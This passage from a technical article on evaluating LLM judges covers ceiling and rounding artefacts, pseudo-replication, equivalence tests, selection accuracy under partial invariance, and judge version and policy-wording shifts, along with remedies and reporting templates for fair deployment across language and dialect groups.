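Questions with correct answers provide another test. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated correct answers 3.91 out of 5 on average and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. Showing the judges the correct answer increased the gap to 3.30.

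The developer should run these tests in every group, because a judge may detect errors in standard English but miss them in a dialect. To detect a drop in sensitivity from 50% to 35%, the developer needs about 170 edited texts per group, each made from a different original.

### When the scale runs out of room

A bounded scale can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose adding a source to an answer raises the judge's underlying score by one point in both groups. Group A's answers go from 3.5 to 4.5. Group B's would go from 4.5 to 5.5, but the scale stops at 5, so the recorded gain is 1.0 in A and 0.5 in B.

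Rounding can create a false effect even in the middle of the scale. Suppose a model's hidden score for a person is 2.2, two identity attributes each add 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. With either attribute alone, the hidden score is 2.4 and the reported score is 2, but with both, the hidden score is 2.6 and the reported score is 3. The attributes seem to matter only in combination, although their effects on the hidden score add up. If one attribute is group membership and the other is a difference in quality, the same artefact looks like non-uniform DIF.

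To see how often this happens, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, used language models' questionnaire answers about invented Indian personas to build 150 datasets with no real interactions between attributes. Their own method compares each of 738 subgroups with the sum of its separate attribute effects, and is designed to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets. When answers were rounded to the questionnaire's scale, it raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets. The other published methods they tried did so in at least 73%.

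A judge can also leave part of the scale unused. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, two AI judges scored the same conversations. The second judge rarely gave a 0, so its average for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the first. This left less room for the other conversations to score higher. In one set of 24 tests, 22 effects were significant under the first judge and 12 under the second. For two Claude models, the effects became negative. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically (correlation 0.98), so checking rankings would not have revealed the problem.

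The developer can first count how many scores each group has at the top and bottom of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges' ratings bunch near the top and often tie. The developer can then replace the linear model with one for ordered scores, such as the graded response model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced numbers can reverse an estimated effect, and that more data won't correct the error.

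Transforming the scores can also help show whether an interaction comes from the scale's limits. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), an audit of simulated mental health patients, converted 0–24 totals to log-odds. The share of variance due to interactions fell only from 1.31% to 1.02%, so the scale's limits didn't explain most of it. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) explains that some interactions disappear under a suitable transformation, but reversals don't. If better evidence raises average scores in one group and lowers them in the other, a ceiling can't be the cause.

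No transformation of the scores can recover differences that the judge never recorded. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test that became too easy for the people taking it. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the correlation between estimated and true ability rank fell from about 0.54 to 0.28 in the top fifth. Changing the model's scale made almost no difference.

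The developer can instead check whether the group gap persists among texts far from the limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) used this check in a study of how earlier scores influence judges. Scores fell more when they started near the top of a five-point scale, but they still fell by an average of 0.227 points when they started lower, so a ceiling could not fully explain the drop. It is safer to choose the texts by expert ratings than by the judge's own scores, which include its errors.

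The developer could also rerun the judge on a wider scale, but this may change more than the ceiling. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing one feature of a rating scale moved about 20% of texts into a different category. The developer should therefore rescore both groups and compare the gap between them, rather than comparing one group's new scores with the other's old scores.

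### Many scores from few cases

Scoring the same answers repeatedly can make chance differences look significant. Suppose a developer scores 50 answers from each group 20 times, which gives 1,000 scores per group. The formula for the effective number of judges applies here too, with the scores for one answer in place of the judges. If those scores have a correlation of 0.9, 20 of them carry about as much information as 1.1 independent scores, so each group has the equivalent of about 55 independent scores. With a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.15 points between the groups looks highly significant if the developer counts every score as a separate case (z = 3.4), but it is well within chance with 55 independent scores per group (z = 0.8).

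This error is likely when an analysis has far more scores than texts, writers or models, and its intervals are suspiciously narrow. To check, the developer draws whole answers at random with replacement, keeping all the scores for each answer together, then recalculates the gap. Repeating this a thousand times or more gives a spread of results from which the developer can calculate a realistic interval. Chen and colleagues resampled original sentences this way because several edits of one sentence share its content. If each writer contributed several answers, the developer should resample writers instead of answers.

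In a comparison of model families, the independent cases are the models. With two families of three models each, there are only 20 ways to assign the family labels, so a two-sided test that shuffles them can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if each model writes a million answers. The developer should either test more models or limit the conclusion to those six.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* notes that repeating one prompt measures only the randomness of the judge's output, while a deployed judge also depends on the wording of its instructions. The paper recommends paraphrasing the instructions while keeping the answers and checklist fixed, and shows that three versions are too few for a precise estimate.

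### Trivial differences and faulty comparisons

Even with independent cases, a very large sample makes negligible differences statistically significant. With 50,000 texts per group and a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.02 points has a p-value of about 0.002. The developer can avoid this problem with an equivalence test, which means choosing in advance a margin too small to matter, such as 0.10 points in either direction, and checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within it. Here the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03, so the gap is real but negligible.

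The same test prevents a false pass in a small sample. With 200 texts per group, a gap of 0.08 points isn't significant, but its 90% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.24. The data are consistent with no bias and with a bias more than twice the margin, so the developer needs more texts.

A large, significant gap can also come from texts that aren't comparable. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examined an apparent effect of instruction wording on how language models treated job applicants of different races. The effect vanished when the researchers compared the same applications under each wording, with estimates of −0.01 and −0.02 rating points. Both intervals lay within the preset margin of 0.09 points either side of zero.

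Test materials can be broken. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish and English test in which a length limit cut one model's answers to a few words. The damaged answers produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between the languages. Comparing answer lengths or reading a few dozen answers would have revealed the problem, which no significance test would have caught.

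### Signs and checks

| Error | Sign in the output | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias on every item in proportion to its loading | One group scores lower on every item, and the model fits well | Expert ratings or matched texts |
| A judge that ignores the construct | Often none, since the model can fit well in every group | Edits that change the construct, in every group |
| Ceiling or floor | Many scores at one end of the scale, and smaller effects there | A model for ordered scores, and texts away from the limit |
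| Rounding | A combined effect of group and quality that depends on the cut points | A finer scale applied to both groups |
| Repeated outputs treated as separate cases | Far more scores than texts, writers or models | Resampling of whole texts, writers or models |
| Very large sample | A tiny p-value for a tiny gap | An interval compared with a margin set in advance |
| Small sample | No significant gap, but a wide interval | The same comparison with a margin |
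| Faulty or unmatched texts | A gap that comes mostly from one source of texts | Reading the texts, and rerunning the test on a shared set |

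## Deciding whether a judge may be deployed, and when to test again

The number of wrong decisions a judge will cause depends on what the developer does with the scores, so the developer can't estimate it from a failed invariance test alone.

Suppose a judge used as a safety filter gives harmless texts scores that follow a standard normal distribution in both group A and group B. With a cutoff of 1.645, it flags 5% of the harmless texts in each group. If the judge instead adds 0.3 standard deviations to every score in group B, texts that would have scored above 1.345 cross the cutoff, and it flags 8.9% of B's harmless texts. Out of 10,000 harmless texts per group, it blocks about 890 in B and 500 in A. If the developer raises the cutoff so that it flags only 1% of A's harmless texts, it flags 2.1% of B's. The higher cutoff blocks fewer harmless texts in both groups, but B's rate rises from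 about 1.8 times A's to 2.1 times.

The same shift may not matter when the developer is ranking models. If 40% of every model's test answers belong to group B, every average rises by 0.12 standard deviations and the order stays the same. The ranking can change only if the models differ in how much group B text they write. A model with 60% would gain 0.12 standard deviations relative to a model with 20%, which could reverse a close result.

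### From a failed test to wrong decisions

Fit indices don't show how many decisions a biased test would get wrong. Lai and Zhang (2021), in *Classification Accuracy of Multidimensional Tests*, imagine a manager who selects the top 10% of applicants from two equally qualified groups of the same size. Biased items could lead the manager to select 13.4% of one group and 6.7% of the other. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the groups' average scores is enough to produce this difference in selection rates.

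Roger Millsap and Oi-man Kwok published a method for calculating such effects in 2004. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*, provide software for it and explain the steps. The analyst first uses the fitted factor model to work out how total scores are distributed in each group:

mean = Σν + κΣλ

variance = (Σλ)² × var(θ) + Σvar(ε)

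Here κ is the group's average θ, and the sums run over the criteria. The analyst sets a cutoff on the total score and a level of θ at which a text deserves to pass, and calculates how often the two give different results. Finally, the analyst repeats the calculation with the same measurement parameters in both groups, because error rates can differ between groups that differ in θ even if the judge treats them alike.

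We can apply the method to the four-criterion judge that scores group B's clarity 0.6 points too low. Suppose each criterion has a residual variance of 0.25, and a system releases answers with a total score of at least 16 out of 20. An answer counts as good if its expected total from a fair judge is at least 16, and 39% of the answers in each group are good.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
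| All answers released | 40% | 33% |
| Good answers released (sensitivity) | 88% | 78% |
| Poor answers withheld (specificity) | 91% | 96% |
| Released answers that are good | 87% | 93% |

The system withholds 22% of B's good answers and 12% of A's. A developer who checked only the quality of released answers would think the system worked better for B.

Small biases can add up or cancel out across criteria, so the developer has to look at the total score. *Review of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compared men's and women's answers to a depression questionnaire and found trivial or small differences on single items. Together, these differences shifted the total score by 0.464, which the paper classed as a moderate effect.

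Few researchers take this step. Lai and colleagues found 79 empirical studies of invariance that cited Millsap and Kwok, and only one had carried out the analysis. A developer with enough expert-labelled texts can skip the factor model and count the wrong decisions in each group at the planned cutoff. This count also detects a penalty spread across all the criteria.

*Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance in Latent Variable Models* (Oberski, 2014) proposes a statistic for comparisons of averages, the EPC-interest, which estimates how much the comparison would change if the analyst let a particular loading or intercept differ between groups. In the clarity example, letting one intercept differ moves B's estimated average quality from −0.18 to zero, so this failure of invariance matters. The developer can also fit one model that holds the parameter equal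 across groups and another that lets it differ, then compare the conclusions, as *Validation of the Kidsights Measurement Tool* did for a questionnaire on child development.

### The level of invariance each use needs

| Use | What has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking within one group | Valid scores in that group | Picking the best of several answers in Korean |
| Comparing relationships | Equal loadings | Asking whether quality rises with length at the same rate in two languages |
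| Comparing group averages | Equal loadings and intercepts | Asking whether a chatbot answers worse in Swahili |
| Applying one cutoff to individual texts | Equal loadings, intercepts and residual variances | Blocking messages or passing essays |

Unequal intercepts are the main problem when comparing averages. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* found that they substantially changed the difference between groups' total scores, while unequal loadings had only small effects. Unequal loadings still matter to a developer who uses a cutoff, because a lower loading in one group can lower the scores of its best texts without changing its average.

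Unequal noise also matters at a cutoff. If the filter's scores for B's harmless texts have the right average but a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the filter flags 8.5% of those texts, almost as many as with the 0.3 shift.

Even under strict invariance, the same score can mean a different expected quality in each group. A theorem of Millsap's, which Sočan discusses, implies that restrictive conditions must hold for a judge both to treat equally good texts alike and to give scores that mean the same thing in every group. The developer may therefore have to choose between the two. For a filter or an essay grader, treating equally good texts alike is easier to defend, because the alternative can hold a text to a higher standard just because other texts from its group are worse.

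### Remedies and what they cost

**Removing or rewriting a criterion.** In the clarity example, if the developer removes the criterion and keeps the same standard of quality, the system releases 87% of group B's good answers instead of 78%. For group A, the share falls by about one percentage point because three scores are less precise than four. If the judge took only 0.05 points off B's clarity scores, removal would slightly lower the share for both groups, so the criterion would be worth keeping. Lai and Zhang make the same point about tests for people, in which a slightly biased item can be worth keeping if it is informative enough. Removal also narrows the construct, because the rubric no longer measures clarity. Rewriting the criterion keeps clarity in the rubric, but the developer then has a new instrument to test.

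**Recalibrating by group.** Raising group B's cutoff from 1.645 to 1.945 brings its false alarm rate back to 5%. Whether this is safe depends on how the judge scores B's harmful texts. Suppose harmful texts in group A score 2.5 on average, so the filter catches 80% of them. If the judge adds 0.3 to the scores of all of B's texts, harmful and harmless, the new cutoff catches 80% of the harmful ones in B too. If it adds 0.3 only to the harmless ones, detection in B falls from 80% to 71%. The developer therefore needs labelled harmful and harmless texts from each group.

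The main objection to group-specific cutoffs is that the same text can pass or fail depending on the group assigned to its author. The assignment may come from a dialect classifier that makes mistakes, and some people write in more than one dialect. Users may also learn to imitate the group with the more lenient cutoff. In US employment testing, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cutoffs based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

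The argument for separate cutoffs is that a single cutoff on a biased score already applies two standards. This is convincing if the developer has shown that the gap is measurement bias and can observe the group directly, as with the language of a text. It is much weaker for dialects or demographic groups, where the labels are uncertain and the reference measure may be biased against the group. The argument also doesn't justify adjusting for a group's average quality. If 80% of the variance in scores reflects quality and B's texts are half a unit worse on average, the pass mark would have to be 0.125 units higher for B to correspond to the same expected quality in both groups, and equally good texts from B would then fail more often.

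**Reporting groups separately.** A developer can publish a model's results for each language without ranking the languages. This takes little effort and works well for research or a leaderboard, but it doesn't help someone whose message a filter has blocked.

**Sending cases to people.** Instead of giving B its own cutoff, the developer could send every text that scores between 1.645 and 1.945 to a human reviewer. In the example, this range contains 241 of 10,000 harmless texts in A and 393 in B, plus any harmful texts with those scores. This method doesn't require knowing the author's group. B's authors get more of the reviews because more of their texts fall in the range. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they may share the judge's bias. Sending them only the judge's low-confidence cases is riskier, because a judge can be wrong with high confidence about one dialect in particular.

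Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the whole test has to be repeated afterwards, because removing one bias can strengthen another.

### Whether the criteria are too strict

Some researchers think invariance tests reject too many useful measures. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that much of the failure in international surveys is an arithmetical effect of scales with fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 5, a country with an average of 3 can have a standard deviation as high as 2, but a country with an average of 4.8 can't exceed 0.87. Its answers have less room to vary together, so the items may seem poorly related even if people understand them well. Welzel and colleagues would rather ask whether scores relate to outside variables as theory predicts. In an earlier statement of this view, published by Rudnev (2016) in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*,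 Welzel objects to treating internal coherence as the main test of a measure.

In *The mismeasure of culture*, Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) applied this approach to eight questions about whether society is fair, answered in 30 countries. The factor model fitted badly in countries such as Serbia and Lebanon, where most people thought their system was unfair and answers were most uniform. Alignment cut the standard deviation of the country averages from 0.70 to 0.14. But the unadjusted averages correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good governance, and they predicted two of three outside measures better than the aligned averages did. Kusano and colleagues conclude that alignment removed real differences between countries.

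The critics are right that some researchers reject comparisons after a failed invariance test without checking whether the failure matters. *Mental Health and Well-being Measures for Mean Comparison and Screening in Adolescents* found unequal intercepts across sex and age in all five single-trait questionnaires. It advised against comparing average total scores without having examined how much the unequal intercepts changed those averages.

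*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) offers good replies to the rest of the argument. It points out that factor models for ordered categories can handle answers near the end of a scale. This may not solve the whole problem, since Kusano and colleagues used an estimator commonly chosen for ordered data and still found poor fit in countries with extreme answers. The more important objection is that correlating group averages with outside variables already assumes that the averages are comparable.

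Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) accept that narrow use of factor analysis can mislead, but argue in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* that biased scores can also produce the expected correlations. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues, confirms this in a simulation. In general, shifts in the intercepts made correlations with outside variables weaker and less stable, but the correlations became stronger when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and weaker when it ran in the opposite direction.

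An AI judge could easily have a bias that strengthens these correlations. Suppose answers really are worse in languages with less training data, and the correlation between quality and the amount of data is 0.6. If a judge scores quality accurately but also takes off half a standard deviation of quality for each standard deviation less data, its scores correlate with the amount of data at 0.81. A developer who treated a higher correlation as evidence of validity would prefer the biased judge.

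Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintain that the failures are artifacts and don't impair their index's ability to explain and predict other variables. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, takes the middle position that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary.

The critics' approach best suits research on AI judges across many languages, where the aim is to explain broad differences and good outside measures exist, such as whether users completed their tasks. It is a poor fit for a test of two dialects, because two averages can't establish a correlation, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that it needs many varied groups. They also regard invariance testing as a powerful tool for selecting individuals, so a developer can't use their argument to skip it for a filter, an essay grader or any other judge that applies a cutoff to people's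 work.

### When an old result stops applying

An invariance result covers the judge, instructions and populations in the test. Replacing the judge raises the question of whether invariance holds between the old and new versions. These are in effect two raters, and *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments* applies the definition of invariance to raters as well as groups.

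*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* compared three judge models with newer versions on the same 348 machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially chosen test proposals, but the difference was small and uncertain on the rest. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. Among the top 30% of proposals by score, changing from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 replaced 59%. Much of this was noise, because rerunning a single version also changed the selection. The new version added only 14 percentage points to that turnover, compared with 35 for Gemma.

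The study proposes a check of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use:

| Problem | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Scores no longer separate good from bad | More than half the texts get one score, or sound and flawed texts differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't deploy |
| The order of texts has changed | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeated runs of either version | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
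| Only the level has changed | More than 10% of texts cross the cutoff | Calibrate |

The order of the checks is sensible, because no adjustment can recover differences that a judge no longer records. The exact limits are less certain, because the researchers set them after seeing some of the data. On the larger set of proposals, all three replacements showed the second sign, including the Qwen one, which the researchers treat mainly as a change of level.

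A small test set can also understate the problem. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 test proposals and 0.73 stricter on the larger set. The share of proposals that crossed the cutoff was 12.5% on the small set and 33% on the larger one, which calibration reduced to 19%.

Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive MiniMax models on four datasets and found no significant change in accuracy in any of its nine comparisons. The models still may not be interchangeable, because two equally accurate judges can make mistakes on different texts. Reversing the order of the answers still changed 14.7% of the verdicts from the newest model, MiniMax-M2.7.

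Neither study divided its texts by the author's dialect or language, so a developer has to add that comparison. If the change in score between versions has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a change that is 0.3 larger in one group than in the other would take about 175 texts per group. The check of 200 calls is too small for this, but it could still rule out a judge that no longer separates good texts from bad ones. Severity also shifted between versions of essay judges, so the problem is probably not limited to research proposals.

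**Changes in policy wording.** *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges that decide whether records of AI agents' actions comply with a written safety policy. The researchers reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. To allow for random variation, the researchers also reran the original prompt and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the rerun from the share that changed after the rewording.

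For four small judges, rewording the policies changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond that baseline. The largest single effect was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash, and came from restructuring the policy's sentences. Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front had a 9.1% effect on DeepSeek-V3.2. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

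For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, a meaningful policy change had an effect several times larger than a meaningless one. Their figures therefore don't support their conclusion that the judges react to both with comparable strength. They also report that, under equivalent policies, 18% to 43% of the small judges' changed verdicts concerned clear cases. The figure for GPT-5.6-sol was 31%, but many of its reversals were probably random variation, because it had no excess changes. The results still show that an edit that doesn't alter a policy's meaning can change enough verdicts to matter in a close comparison.

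This kind of invariance differs from invariance between populations. Weng and colleagues kept the agent's behavior fixed and varied the instrument, so a judge could pass their test and still penalize a dialect. But a new wording can change the gap between groups even if it affects every text equally. If it raises all scores in the filter example by another 0.2, the false alarm rate rises from 5.0% to 7.4% in group A and from 8.9% to 12.6% in group B, so the gap grows from 3.9 to 5.2 percentage points.

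**Changes in the population.** A result for American and Nigerian English does not show whether the judge measures the same thing in Indian English, and a result for one family of models may not apply to the next. A change in the share of texts that are harmful also matters, even if the judge works as before. If the judge flags 80% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones, 64% of flagged texts are harmful when one text in ten is harmful, but only 14% are when one in a hundred is. When this share changes, the developer should recalculate the effect on decisions, but may not need to test the measurement again.

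### What to report before deployment

Several groups have published tools or templates for documenting judges. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, offer software from the RAND Corporation that builds and runs stress tests for any combination of model and rubric. Usami and colleagues propose a datasheet, Weng and colleagues a "Judge Card", and Yang and colleagues a list of minimum contents. None of them asks for a comparison between populations with a reference measure, which leaves several gaps:

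| What to report | Where a template exists |
|---|---|
| Judge version, output format, parsing rule and test date | Judge Card |
| Share of outputs that the software could not read, by group | Yang and colleagues' list, but not by group |
| False preferences, order effects and sensitivity to known differences in quality, by group | Usami and colleagues' datasheet, but not by group |
| Verdicts that change when the policy is reworded | Judge Card |
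| How the developer defined the groups and obtained the reference measure | None of these |
| Gap between groups at equal quality, with an interval and a margin set in advance | None of these |
| Wrong flags and missed harms in each group at the planned cutoff | None of these |
| Remedy chosen, its cost and the changes that require a new test | None of these |

The Judge Card also combines its results into one score from 0 to 1. The separate figures are more useful, because Weng and colleagues chose the weights themselves and the ranking of judges changed when they used a second policy. If the report gives agreement with human labels, it should also give the agreement achievable from surface features alone. Chen and colleagues put this at 55% to 67% across five public datasets.

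Unreadable outputs are easy to overlook. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed output for about a fifth of the equivalent rewrites. Counting those cases as changed verdicts raised its excess rate from 7.6% to 26.6%. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer and did not count how often this happened. If a safety filter treated unreadable verdicts as "safe" and they were more common in one language, it would let more harmful texts through in that language, but an analysis of only the readable scores would show no bias.
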